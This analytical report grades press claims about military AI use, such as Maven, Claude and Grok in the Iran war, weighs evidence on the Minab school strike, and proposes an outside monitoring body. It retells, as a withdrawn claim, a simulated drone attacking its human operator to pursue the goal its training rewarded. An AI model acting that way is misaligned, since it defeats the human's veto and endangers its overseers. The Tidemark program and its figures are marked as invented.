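| Mar 2021 | Kargu-2 drones attacked people in Libya without an operator | UN report with one confidential source | Decision | No flight log or recovered drone settles it | Unresolved |
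| May 2023 | A US Air Force AI drone killed its operator in a simulation | Named officer | Use by a unit | The officer withdrew it | Wrong |
| Apr 2024 | Israel's Lavender program picked out people to bomb | Six anonymous officers | Decision | A lecture and later interviews support its role but not all the figures | Partly confirmed |
| 2025 | Chinese military bodies use DeepSeek | Tenders and contract awards | Use by a unit | Congressional committees found more notices but no live operation | Unresolved |
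| Aug 2025 | Israel's Unit 8200 stores intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud | Press investigation | Use by a unit | Microsoft found evidence for "elements" of it | Partly confirmed |
| Feb 2026 | US forces used Claude in the capture of Maduro | Anonymous sources | Named operation | A senior official spoke as though it were true | Partly confirmed |
| Feb 2026 | xAI agreed to supply Grok for classified systems | Press report | Purchase | The Pentagon's May list includes xAI's owner, SpaceX | Confirmed |
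| Mar 2026 | AI produced hundreds of target recommendations in the Iran war | Press reports | Named operation | The Pentagon's AI chief said forces used Maven in the strikes | Partly confirmed |
| Apr 2026 | Google signed an agreement for classified work | One anonymous source | Purchase | Google and the Pentagon confirmed it | Confirmed |
| May 2026 | Claude already runs on classified networks through Palantir | Trade press | Availability | Court rulings describe classified use through contractors | Confirmed |
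| Jun 2026 | Grok helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran | Press accounts of a sworn statement | Named operation | The accounts disagree about what the statement credits | Unresolved |
| Aug 2026 | A Russian drone chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia | Wreckage and Ukrainian officials | Decision | The public account of its software still comes from Ukraine | Unresolved |
| Oct 2026 | Trump consulted Grok about capturing Maduro | Anonymous sources | Named operation | No official record supports it so far | Unresolved |
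| During 2026 | AI contributed to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran | Press reports | Decision | No public record links a program to the choice of target | Unresolved |

Some of these grades are debatable. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in May that US forces had used the Maven Smart System for strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. His statement supports the March reports that AI was involved, but not their count of recommendations. On Minab, *Drawing the Line* declines to blame an AI system because there was too little public evidence.

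The June claim comes from a sworn statement Stanley gave to a federal court in Mississippi. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Grok was in use within Maven, and that Maven had "enabled US forces" to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Common Dreams applied the same quotation to Grok itself. If Dawn's reading is right, Grok may have been added to Maven after those strikes, since Claude was the first model to power Maven. Outsiders would have to read the statement to find out which reading is correct.

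The table counts the October claim only as use in a named operation, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that AI affected a decision. Radio Santa Fe's *Trump consultó a la IA de Elon Musk antes de capturar* (2026) reports that, according to Time magazine's sources, Trump met Elon Musk secretly in December 2025 and asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured Maduro. Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. One source said Trump came away convinced that Grok was "great", but that doesn't show that the answer changed the plan.

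### Which levels held up

| Level | Claims | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Availability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use by a unit | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Named operation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Decision | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

All four claims about purchase or availability were confirmed, but none of the four about decisions was. If the four confirmations had fallen at random among those eight claims, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 70. The claims were not a random sample, however, so this figure overstates the strength of the pattern.

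The counts are also very small. If only half of all purchase and availability claims were confirmed, all four in a set of four would still be confirmed about 6% of the time. One of the four was easy to get right, since Anthropic had been describing its classified work in court for weeks before the trade press wrote about it in May. McFaul and Bresnick's heading that the Chinese military "is acquiring" advanced American chips rests on tenders and remains unconfirmed. Including it would make the count four out of five.

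The results also depend on the grading rule, because a claim about a decision has more parts than a claim about a contract and is harder to confirm in full. If partial confirmations count as successes, decisions score one out of four and named operations two out of four, and the difference between levels shrinks but remains.

No later evidence has refuted any of the four claims about decisions, so these results don't show that such claims are usually false. Governments often announce contracts but rarely release target files, so the confirmation rate depends on what officials are willing to disclose as well as on how accurate the reports were. If every partly confirmed claim is mostly right, the number of false claims in the whole table could be as low as one (7%), or as high as seven (47%) if every unresolved claim is false.

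Nine of the fifteen claims date from 2026, so some may need more time. But time alone doesn't explain the pattern. The Kargu-2 claim is still unresolved after more than five years, while outsiders had confirmation of Google's classified agreement within a day.

### Google's classified agreement

On 16 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified settings. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks (Reuters, 2026, *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports*). On 28 April it reported that Google had signed a deal, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify that report (Shah, 2026, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*).

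Google and a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement the same day. Google said it had amended its existing contract, and a spokesperson defended the arrangement to Reuters as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The Pentagon official spoke to Bloomberg, while the Pentagon declined to comment to Reuters. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal as saying it was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among the companies with agreements for classified networks.

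The table grades only the claim that Google signed. The Information also described the contract's terms, and most of those remain unconfirmed:

- The Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.
- The parties agree that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

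The first term, "all lawful use", has the best support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited its own source for it, and the Pentagon's announcement used the similar phrase "lawful operational use". But for the clause on safety settings, Axios relied on The Information. The exact quotations suggest that somebody had seen the contract, but outsiders can't check them against it. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Warren (2026) requested the full wording of all eight companies' agreements. She also asked whether the agreements were identical and how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May.

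Both parties had reasons to confirm the deal quickly. Close to 600 Google employees had signed an open letter opposing it after news of the talks leaked, according to Fortune (2026), so the company needed to answer its staff. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic over its limits on military use. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way, which would be difficult if the deals were secret. Neither party has a similar reason to reveal what a particular unit does with Gemini.

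### The drone that killed its operator

The only claim in the table that proved wrong came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to PolitiFact, he spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023.

The society published highlights of the conference, and Willison (2023) quoted the passage about Hamilton's talk. The passage described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. Training had taught the drone that destroying a site was the preferred result, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle to its mission and attacked the operator.

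The story spread widely online. On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton added, "We've never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson said the service had not run any such simulations, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

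Many readers had good reason to believe the original account. Hamilton's job put him in a position to know, he spoke openly, and the story was unflattering to his own service. It also described a familiar problem in AI research, where a system pursues the goal its training rewarded instead of the one its designers intended. These reasons made the story plausible but didn't confirm it. The published passage didn't say when the test took place, which unit ran it or what software the drone used. A reporter who had asked for any of these details before repeating the story would probably have discovered the mistake.

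The Air Force had an obvious motive to deny the story, so its statement alone would have left the claim unresolved under the grading rule. The claim counts as wrong because Hamilton withdrew it. He might have been pressured to retract it, but nobody appears to have produced a document or witness from the supposed test.

### Claims that nobody can score

Outside observers can score past reports only on the claims that later evidence confirmed or refuted, which can badly distort the results. Suppose reporters publish 40 claims about AI in secret operations, and half are true. Officials later confirm ten of the true ones, because they are proud of those operations, and refute one false one. They don't comment on the other 29. Observers would then calculate that the reports were 91% accurate (10 out of 11), although only half of all the claims were true.

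The record can also make reporters look less accurate than they are, if officials quickly correct false stories but keep the facts that would confirm true ones classified. Outsiders usually can't tell which way the record is skewed, because officials don't explain why they don't respond to a report.

A table of claims leaves out uses of AI that nobody reported, so it can show how often published reports were right but not how many uses reporters missed. Even if every claim in it were correct, outsiders might have found only one secret use in ten, or one in a thousand.

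Some uses become public only by luck. Stanley's statement about Grok came out because the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over pollution, and government lawyers wanted to show that the power supply at issue supported military AI. Without the lawsuit, the public might not have learned that Maven was running Grok.

Researchers could reduce part of the problem by recording every specific claim on the day it appears, including dull ones, and grading them all a few years later. This would keep them from choosing claims whose outcomes they already knew, but they still couldn't count the uses that nobody reported.

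### Estimates that later met official figures

Official numbers allow a stricter test, because they show how far off an outside estimate was. The US government released two such numbers on secret military matters. The first, released in 2010, was on nuclear weapons, and the second, released in 2016, was on deaths from counterterrorism strikes.

The fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, released on 3 May 2010, put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated about 5,200 in February 2009. Its analyst Hans Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the estimate was only 87 warheads off. The two figures are for dates seven months apart and the stockpile was probably shrinking, so the estimate may have been even closer when it appeared.

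The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 473 strikes between 20 January 2009 and the end of 2015 in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It put the deaths at 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths, according to Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

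| What outsiders estimated | Outside figure | Official figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear warheads, 2009 | About 5,200 | 5,113 | 1.7% too high |
| US nuclear warheads, 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | 3.2% too low |
| Minimum number of people killed in strikes, 2009–2015 | 2,753 | 2,436 | 13% higher |
| Civilians killed in strikes, 2009–2015 | 380–801 | 64–116 | Six to seven times as high |

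The nuclear estimates were close partly because officials had already revealed a lot. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and it reached that goal in December 2007. Half of the 2001 stockpile of 10,526 warheads is 5,263, which is within 3% of the figure released in 2010. Warheads are also physical objects whose number changes slowly, so an analyst can correct last year's estimate instead of starting again.

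Kristensen's 2013 estimate also relied on an official hint. In an email, a senior nuclear official had put the reduction in the stockpile since 1967 at "approximately 85%". When the government released the real number, Kristensen wrote in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that it was a reduction of about 84%. The exact figure is 84.6%, so the official's rounding was fair. A reduction that rounds to 85% would leave between about 4,530 and 4,840 warheads, and both the estimate and the official number fall within that range.

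The official "stockpile" figure and the Federation's estimate also used the same definition, which excluded retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. In 2010 Kristensen put the total number of assembled warheads, including retired ones, at close to 9,600. An analyst who compared that total with the official 5,113 would have mistaken a difference in definition for a large disagreement.

ODNI and outside groups didn't agree on whom to count as a civilian in the strikes. ODNI excluded anyone who belonged to an armed group, took a direct part in hostilities or was otherwise a lawful target in self-defence. It said the government could use secret intelligence to identify such people, while outside groups relied on press reports and some field research. So if neighbours described a man as a farmer, outside groups might count him as a civilian while ODNI counted him as a combatant.

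This probably explains only part of the gap. If both sides had counted the same dead and only labelled them differently, their totals would have matched. But the Bureau's minimum total was 317 higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilians was 316 higher. The near match suggests that the Bureau counted people who were missing from the official figures altogether, though it may be a coincidence, because minimums from hundreds of separate strikes don't subtract neatly.

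The two sides may also have counted different strikes. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, counted 528 strikes under Obama, while the official total was 473. His count ran six months longer, to July 2016, so some of the 55 extra strikes fell outside the official period. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) noted that the differences were hard to reconcile without figures for each strike.

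The official number may be less accurate here. Airwars describes a December 2009 strike in Yemen that killed 41 civilians, and a leaked diplomatic record suggesting that the US government did not know the civilian toll. That strike alone would be more than a third of the official maximum for seven years. The government could count its own warheads in storage, but it often had to judge from a distance who had died in a place its staff couldn't visit.

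Estimates of how many companies have classified AI agreements are like the warhead count, because both sides know what counts as a signed agreement. Claims that AI affected a strike are more like the dispute over civilian deaths. Even if a government released its logs, people could disagree about whether an officer who approved a program's suggestion after 20 seconds had made an independent decision.

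## Combining the evidence on one claim: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics soon suspected that AI had picked the target. A lot of evidence about the strike is now public, but much of it concerns other questions, such as whose missiles they were. Outsiders who want to know what part AI played need to separate these questions and combine the evidence on each.

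### From separate reports to a probability

1. State one claim precisely, with its level.
2. List the evidence for and against it in date order.
3. Merge sources that are not independent.
4. For each remaining item, estimate how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Divide the first number by the second to get a factor.
5. Multiply the starting odds by each factor, then write down the resulting probability and what would change it.

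Take the claim that the Navy used Tidemark, the invented ship-ranking program, in the operation called Slate. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. All numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A well-sourced newspaper report | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Twenty rewrites of that report | 1 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
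| A refusal to comment from a company that never comments | 1 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| A second, independent report | 3 | 18 to 4 | 82% |

A factor of 6 is right for the first report if, for example, its chance of appearing was 30% assuming the claim is true and 5% assuming it is false. The second report gets a factor of only 3 because its source was further from the operation.

The factors are guesses, and the final figure depends heavily on them. If the first report deserved a factor of only 2, that figure would be 60% instead of 82%. Writing the factors down at least lets a critic point to the one that seems wrong. The starting odds can be based on how often similar claims have proved true, but few claims about AI in operations have been settled, so these odds will be rough.

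The public argument about Minab mixes four claims:

- US forces struck the school.
- They relied on outdated intelligence.
- They used the Maven Smart System and Claude in the campaign.
- AI caused this error.

The claim about Maven and Claude is at the fourth level, use in a named operation. The claim that AI caused the error is at the fifth level, an effect on a particular decision.

### How many people died

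The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, published on 11 March, attributed the early figure of at least 175 dead to Iranian state media. In September, the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cited state media for a total of 168 dead, most of them children. But a CNN report carried by the local broadcaster KEYT cited state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The AP may have mistaken the number of children for the total, or CNN may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

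Two later counts are lower. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

| Source of the figure | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, in CNN | 182 | 168 |
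| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The UN mission's figure is the best one to quote. The prosecutor's total is broken down by occupation, but the groups add up to only 155. The two counts may also rely on some of the same records, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Whose missiles hit the school

A satellite image taken about 15 minutes before the reported time of the strike shows no damage to the school, according to The Washington Post. On 8 March a video appeared of a missile hitting a building nearby. Eight munitions experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has. On 9 March President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk.

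The video shows a strike on the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so it alone can't establish what hit the school. Munitions experts also found that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, according to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*.

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces at fault. Officials soon told several other outlets much the same. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials, and an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio cited one. Their accounts make it very likely that the inquiry reached this conclusion. But the officials were all describing the same inquiry, so they count as one source on whether the conclusion was right.

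Later statements support the same conclusion. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), acknowledged on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The State Department rejected the mission's report, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

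The first claim is close to certain, because the missile evidence is separate from the inquiry and a military rarely blames itself for killing children unless it has to.

### Outdated intelligence

The building once belonged to the naval base. The Washington Post found from satellite images that walls had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

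On 11 March, the Post reported more than one explanation for the strike. One source said the building was on an approved target list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether US forces had hit the wrong building. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as part of the base. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) criticised the use of outdated data, but it relied on the Times, so it adds no evidence about the cause.

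CNN's sources gave a harsher account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN reported, citing three people, that the platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to check the old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

A more detailed explanation appeared in August. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

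The Decoder credits this account to the Los Angeles Times but also mentions that the DIA responded to questions from Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times was probably reprinting a Bloomberg story, so the two should count as one source.

The same article, citing the New York Times, says the images used were seven years old. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the walls and the playground. If the date is right, the main problem was an old label that nobody checked against the images, and slightly newer images might not have helped.

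The accounts differ in detail but agree that US records were wrong about what the building was. The UN mission's finding about the point of impact makes the arms-depot explanation less likely, unless the crew had been given the wrong coordinates for the depot. Outdated intelligence is very likely why the school was a target, though the public still can't read the target file.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

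On 9 March Anthropic told a court that the Pentagon had "reportedly" used its tools in the attack on Iran. Its complaint cited press reports for this, so it adds no evidence beyond them. Two days later Cooper said on the record that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but he didn't name them. He also said that humans would always decide what to shoot.

The Washington Post did name them that day. Five people told it that the US and Israeli militaries were both using Maven, and it reported that Claude partly powered the US version. Before the war, Maven had suggested targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

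Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later publicly confirmed Maven's role. The evidence for Claude's role relies more on unnamed sources, whose descriptions differ. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The Decoder went further and wrote that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

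That number may come from a different count. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Software may not have suggested all of those targets, and Claude may not have generated all of Maven's suggestions.

The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 US strikes, and links to Reuters. If that is right, Maven probably supported the Minab strike too. But "supported" could cover choosing a target, planning a missile's route or assessing the damage.

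### Did AI cause the error?

The claim could mean that software wrongly identified the school as a military building. It could also mean that people had mislabelled the building years earlier, that Maven then recommended it as a target, and that staff checked it less carefully because Maven had recommended it. Almost all the public evidence counts against the first version, but the second is much harder to dismiss.

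In Semafor on 18 March, Albergotti made the best early case against blaming AI. Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the base would have been on a target list people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers should also have checked it in the last day or two before the strike. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

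Later reports about the ignored alerts and the unread note strengthened that case. Anyone copying targets by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label. The former senior defence official cited by The Washington Post said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Militaries have also made similar mistakes without modern AI. In 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map, according to Just Security.

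But Semafor's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun, and they mostly described how targeting usually works. The argument about an internet search shows what a well-designed AI system might have caught, not what Maven did. Just Security raised the possibility that Maven had "laundered" the old error by giving it an air of analytical confidence, but also noted that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause.

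The best evidence that AI contributed to the strike is a September investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

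This account explains how Maven could matter even though people made the original mistake. A wrong entry in a database of thousands does no harm until somebody selects it as a target. If Maven moved the school from a dormant list to the first day's targets, and staff had only minutes to check it, the software helped turn an old error into a strike. If planners had already chosen the site for the first day, Maven may have made no difference.

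Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know what happened than Semafor's, because they were involved in reviewing this particular strike. They may also have had reasons to spread the blame beyond the officers who approved it, and outsiders can't compare their account with the review itself. They named other causes too, including that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

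If staff ignored alerts on their own screens, as CNN's report suggests, haste may have mattered more than trust in software. The published summary doesn't say whether the platform with the alerts was Maven. If it was, the same program may have both recommended the school and warned that the information about it was old.

Statements from outside the review add little. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A program that passes on a wrong label can still be working as designed, so the statement may be true even if Maven contributed. Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether Claude was involved, which is unsurprising given how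 little the company can see.

### The unpublished findings and the resulting estimates

The Pentagon's review could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late November. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, according to the CNN report on KEYT, and an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

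Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report from that month that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, but the delay is still poor evidence about AI because the findings would embarrass the Pentagon whether they showed that software or people were at fault.

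The estimates below are judgements based on the public evidence. Each part of the claims about AI has its own estimate, because the evidence for each part differs.

| Claim | Probability | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US forces struck the school | Over 99% | Parts of another country's missile in the school's rubble |
| They relied on outdated intelligence | 95% | A record that whoever approved the strike knew it was a school |
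| They used Maven in the campaign | 99% | Stanley withdrawing his statement |
| They used Claude in the campaign | 95% | Sworn evidence that staff had disconnected it beforehand |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | 85% | Maven's logs, or the dated target list |
| Reliance on Maven contributed to the error | 65% | Proof that planners had chosen the site without Maven |
| AI created the original error | Under 5% | A log showing that software had added the wrong label |

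The 65% figure is the least well supported, because it depends mainly on one news organisation's account of a review that outsiders cannot read, and on a judgement about what staff would have done without Maven. No public evidence shows that Claude in particular handled information about the school.

### How headlines and databases merged the claims

An early headline, on Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, presented the connection as a question, but the OECD's AI incident monitor presented it as a fact. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. "Reportedly" applies only to the name of the system. Yet the entry's explanation says that no direct harm has occurred, and the monitor classifies the event as a hazard. The articles listed beneath the entry are mostly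 about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the software probably merged two stories.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is more careful in its title and description, which use "purportedly" and "reportedly", but its automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause. The entry is based on a Washington Post article that includes a warning against assuming that AI was involved, and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". A researcher who downloaded the database and counted the incidents caused by AI would include Minab without seeing either article's caution.

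After Bloomberg's investigation in September, the headlines became more definite than the evidence. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review found old intelligence, reduced staffing and reliance on Maven all contributed. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) also describes a series of failures, though its headline names only one. The French site Developpez.com names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike in its headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but its summary says that excessive use of Maven "contributed".

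All three depend on Bloomberg, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike. It would have been accurate to write that people involved in an unreleased review said reliance on AI was one of several causes.

Reports can also reuse a figure from one claim to support another. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* puts Maven's targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign at about 60%, implying that roughly two in five targets were wrong. The figure probably comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, two years before the war. According to Air Force Times, those data show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A test of object recognition can't show how many targets in Iran were wrong, and it does little to explain Minab, where the building was in the database under the wrong label.

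## Whether outside monitoring can support oversight

A standing monitoring body could record and grade each claim separately, which the incident databases failed to do for Minab. It couldn't force the Pentagon to answer questions, so it could support oversight mainly by giving a contract number, a program's name and a precise question to people who can demand answers, such as a committee chair or an auditor with a security clearance.

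### What a monitoring body would do

The most urgent job is to save records before they disappear. Each day the body's software would copy new contract entries, tenders, job advertisements and company statements, and store each copy with the date and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Toh and Ayoub report that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed from public databases contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit also took down its guidelines for checking suppliers' AI against the Pentagon's ethical principles. It is unclear whether staff still follow them.

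The archive would support a public register of claims. For Tidemark, the invented ship-ranking program, three entries might look like this:

| Claim | Level | Evidence | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Navy bought Tidemark | Purchase | Contract record | Confirmed | A correction to the record |
| Tidemark runs on a Secret network | Availability | Supplier's statement | Unresolved | A dated security approval |
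| The Navy boarded a boat because of Tidemark | Decision | One anonymous source | Unresolved | The program's log for that day |

Anyone could propose a correction. Staff would keep the old entry visible beside the new one, so readers could count how often a "confirmed" claim later turned out to be wrong. The body would also routinely file records requests, using contract numbers from its own archive, and publish both the records released and the refusals.

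The monitoring body would need a written rule on what to withhold. It could publish a tool's existence, supplier, price and rules for use. It would leave out the names of junior staff, details of current operations and weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The National AI Advisory Committee, an official panel that advises the president, proposed a similar line for police work. Its *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) argues that police agencies should disclose that they use a tool such as face recognition but may keep sensitive operational details secret. The panel limited this argument to law enforcement, and the existence of an intelligence tool can itself be sensitive. In doubtful cases, the monitoring body should ask the agency what harm it expects from publication, but should not give the agency a veto.

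The monitoring body should leave leaked secret documents to news organisations with experienced lawyers, and could then grade the reports they publish. It should also refuse money from the companies and agencies it covers.

### What it might cost

The studies discussed so far suggest that a small team could do much of this work. CSET's two studies of Chinese procurement have three named authors each, and the Brennan Center and Epoch AI studies have two each. But author lists can leave out assistants, editors and engineers, and a register needs constant updating. The budget below uses assumed prices, not any group's accounts.

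| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An editor, three researchers (one of whom reads Chinese), an engineer and a records lawyer, at $150,000 each with benefits | $900,000 |
| Lawsuits | Two a year at $100,000 each | $200,000 |
| Data, computing and satellite images | A fixed allowance | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1,250,000 |

The cost of the lawsuits is the hardest to predict, because one case may end after a single batch of documents and another may last for years. A smaller body with two researchers, a part-time engineer and no lawsuits would cost about $400,000. Storage would be cheap, because a year of notices from the Chinese military's procurement site would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The site posts 25,000 notices a day, which would fill about 0.9 terabytes a year if each took up 100 kilobytes.

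### Who could act on the findings

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Subpoena documents and witnesses, see secret files, cut funding, change the law | The majority party usually controls subpoenas, and members can't freely repeat secrets |
| Inspectors general | Audit their own department from inside, using secret records | They can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary can stop some audits on security grounds |
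| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audit agencies for Congress | Agencies don't have to follow its advice |
| Courts | Order agencies to release records, set aside unlawful decisions | Judges rarely examine military operations |
| Companies | Refuse to renew a contract, disable a service | They may see little of the use and can lose business |
| Employees and officials | Report concerns to inspectors general or Congress, or speak publicly about unclassified matters | They risk their jobs, and prosecution if they disclose secrets |

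Congress has the widest powers, but Toh and Ayoub argue that it has few incentives to challenge the executive on military matters and often lacks the expertise to do so. It abolished its Office of Technology Assessment decades ago. A monitoring body could help with the expertise by telling committee staff which programs and contracts to ask about.

Congress's incentives to investigate may soon change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, predicts many more hearings and subpoenas over the chipmaker Nvidia once Democrats take control of Congress in January. The chair of a defence committee could also subpoena the Minab findings, which members could only request in July. The administration might still resist, and a court fight over a subpoena can last longer than a two-year Congress.

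A single member of Congress can sometimes make a difference without a subpoena. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, and in March Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the plans. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue that sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep the committee among the Pentagon's priorities. But by the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

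Auditors can see much more than outsiders, but their recommendations can take years to carry out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the public version of a report with sensitive details that GAO had issued a month earlier. The Pentagon agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. One was to plan a complete inventory of its AI work, but the Pentagon produced that plan only after an October 2023 executive order led the White House budget office to ask for one. Another, to define who is responsible for what in AI projects, was still open in August 2026, and officials expected to finish in April 2027, five years after the audit.

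Oversight of the Army's augmented-reality headset shows how auditors and legislators can add to each other's work. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. At a hearing the next year, Representative Robert Wittman disclosed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from it. The Army later changed contractors but did not end the program.

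### What earlier disclosures changed

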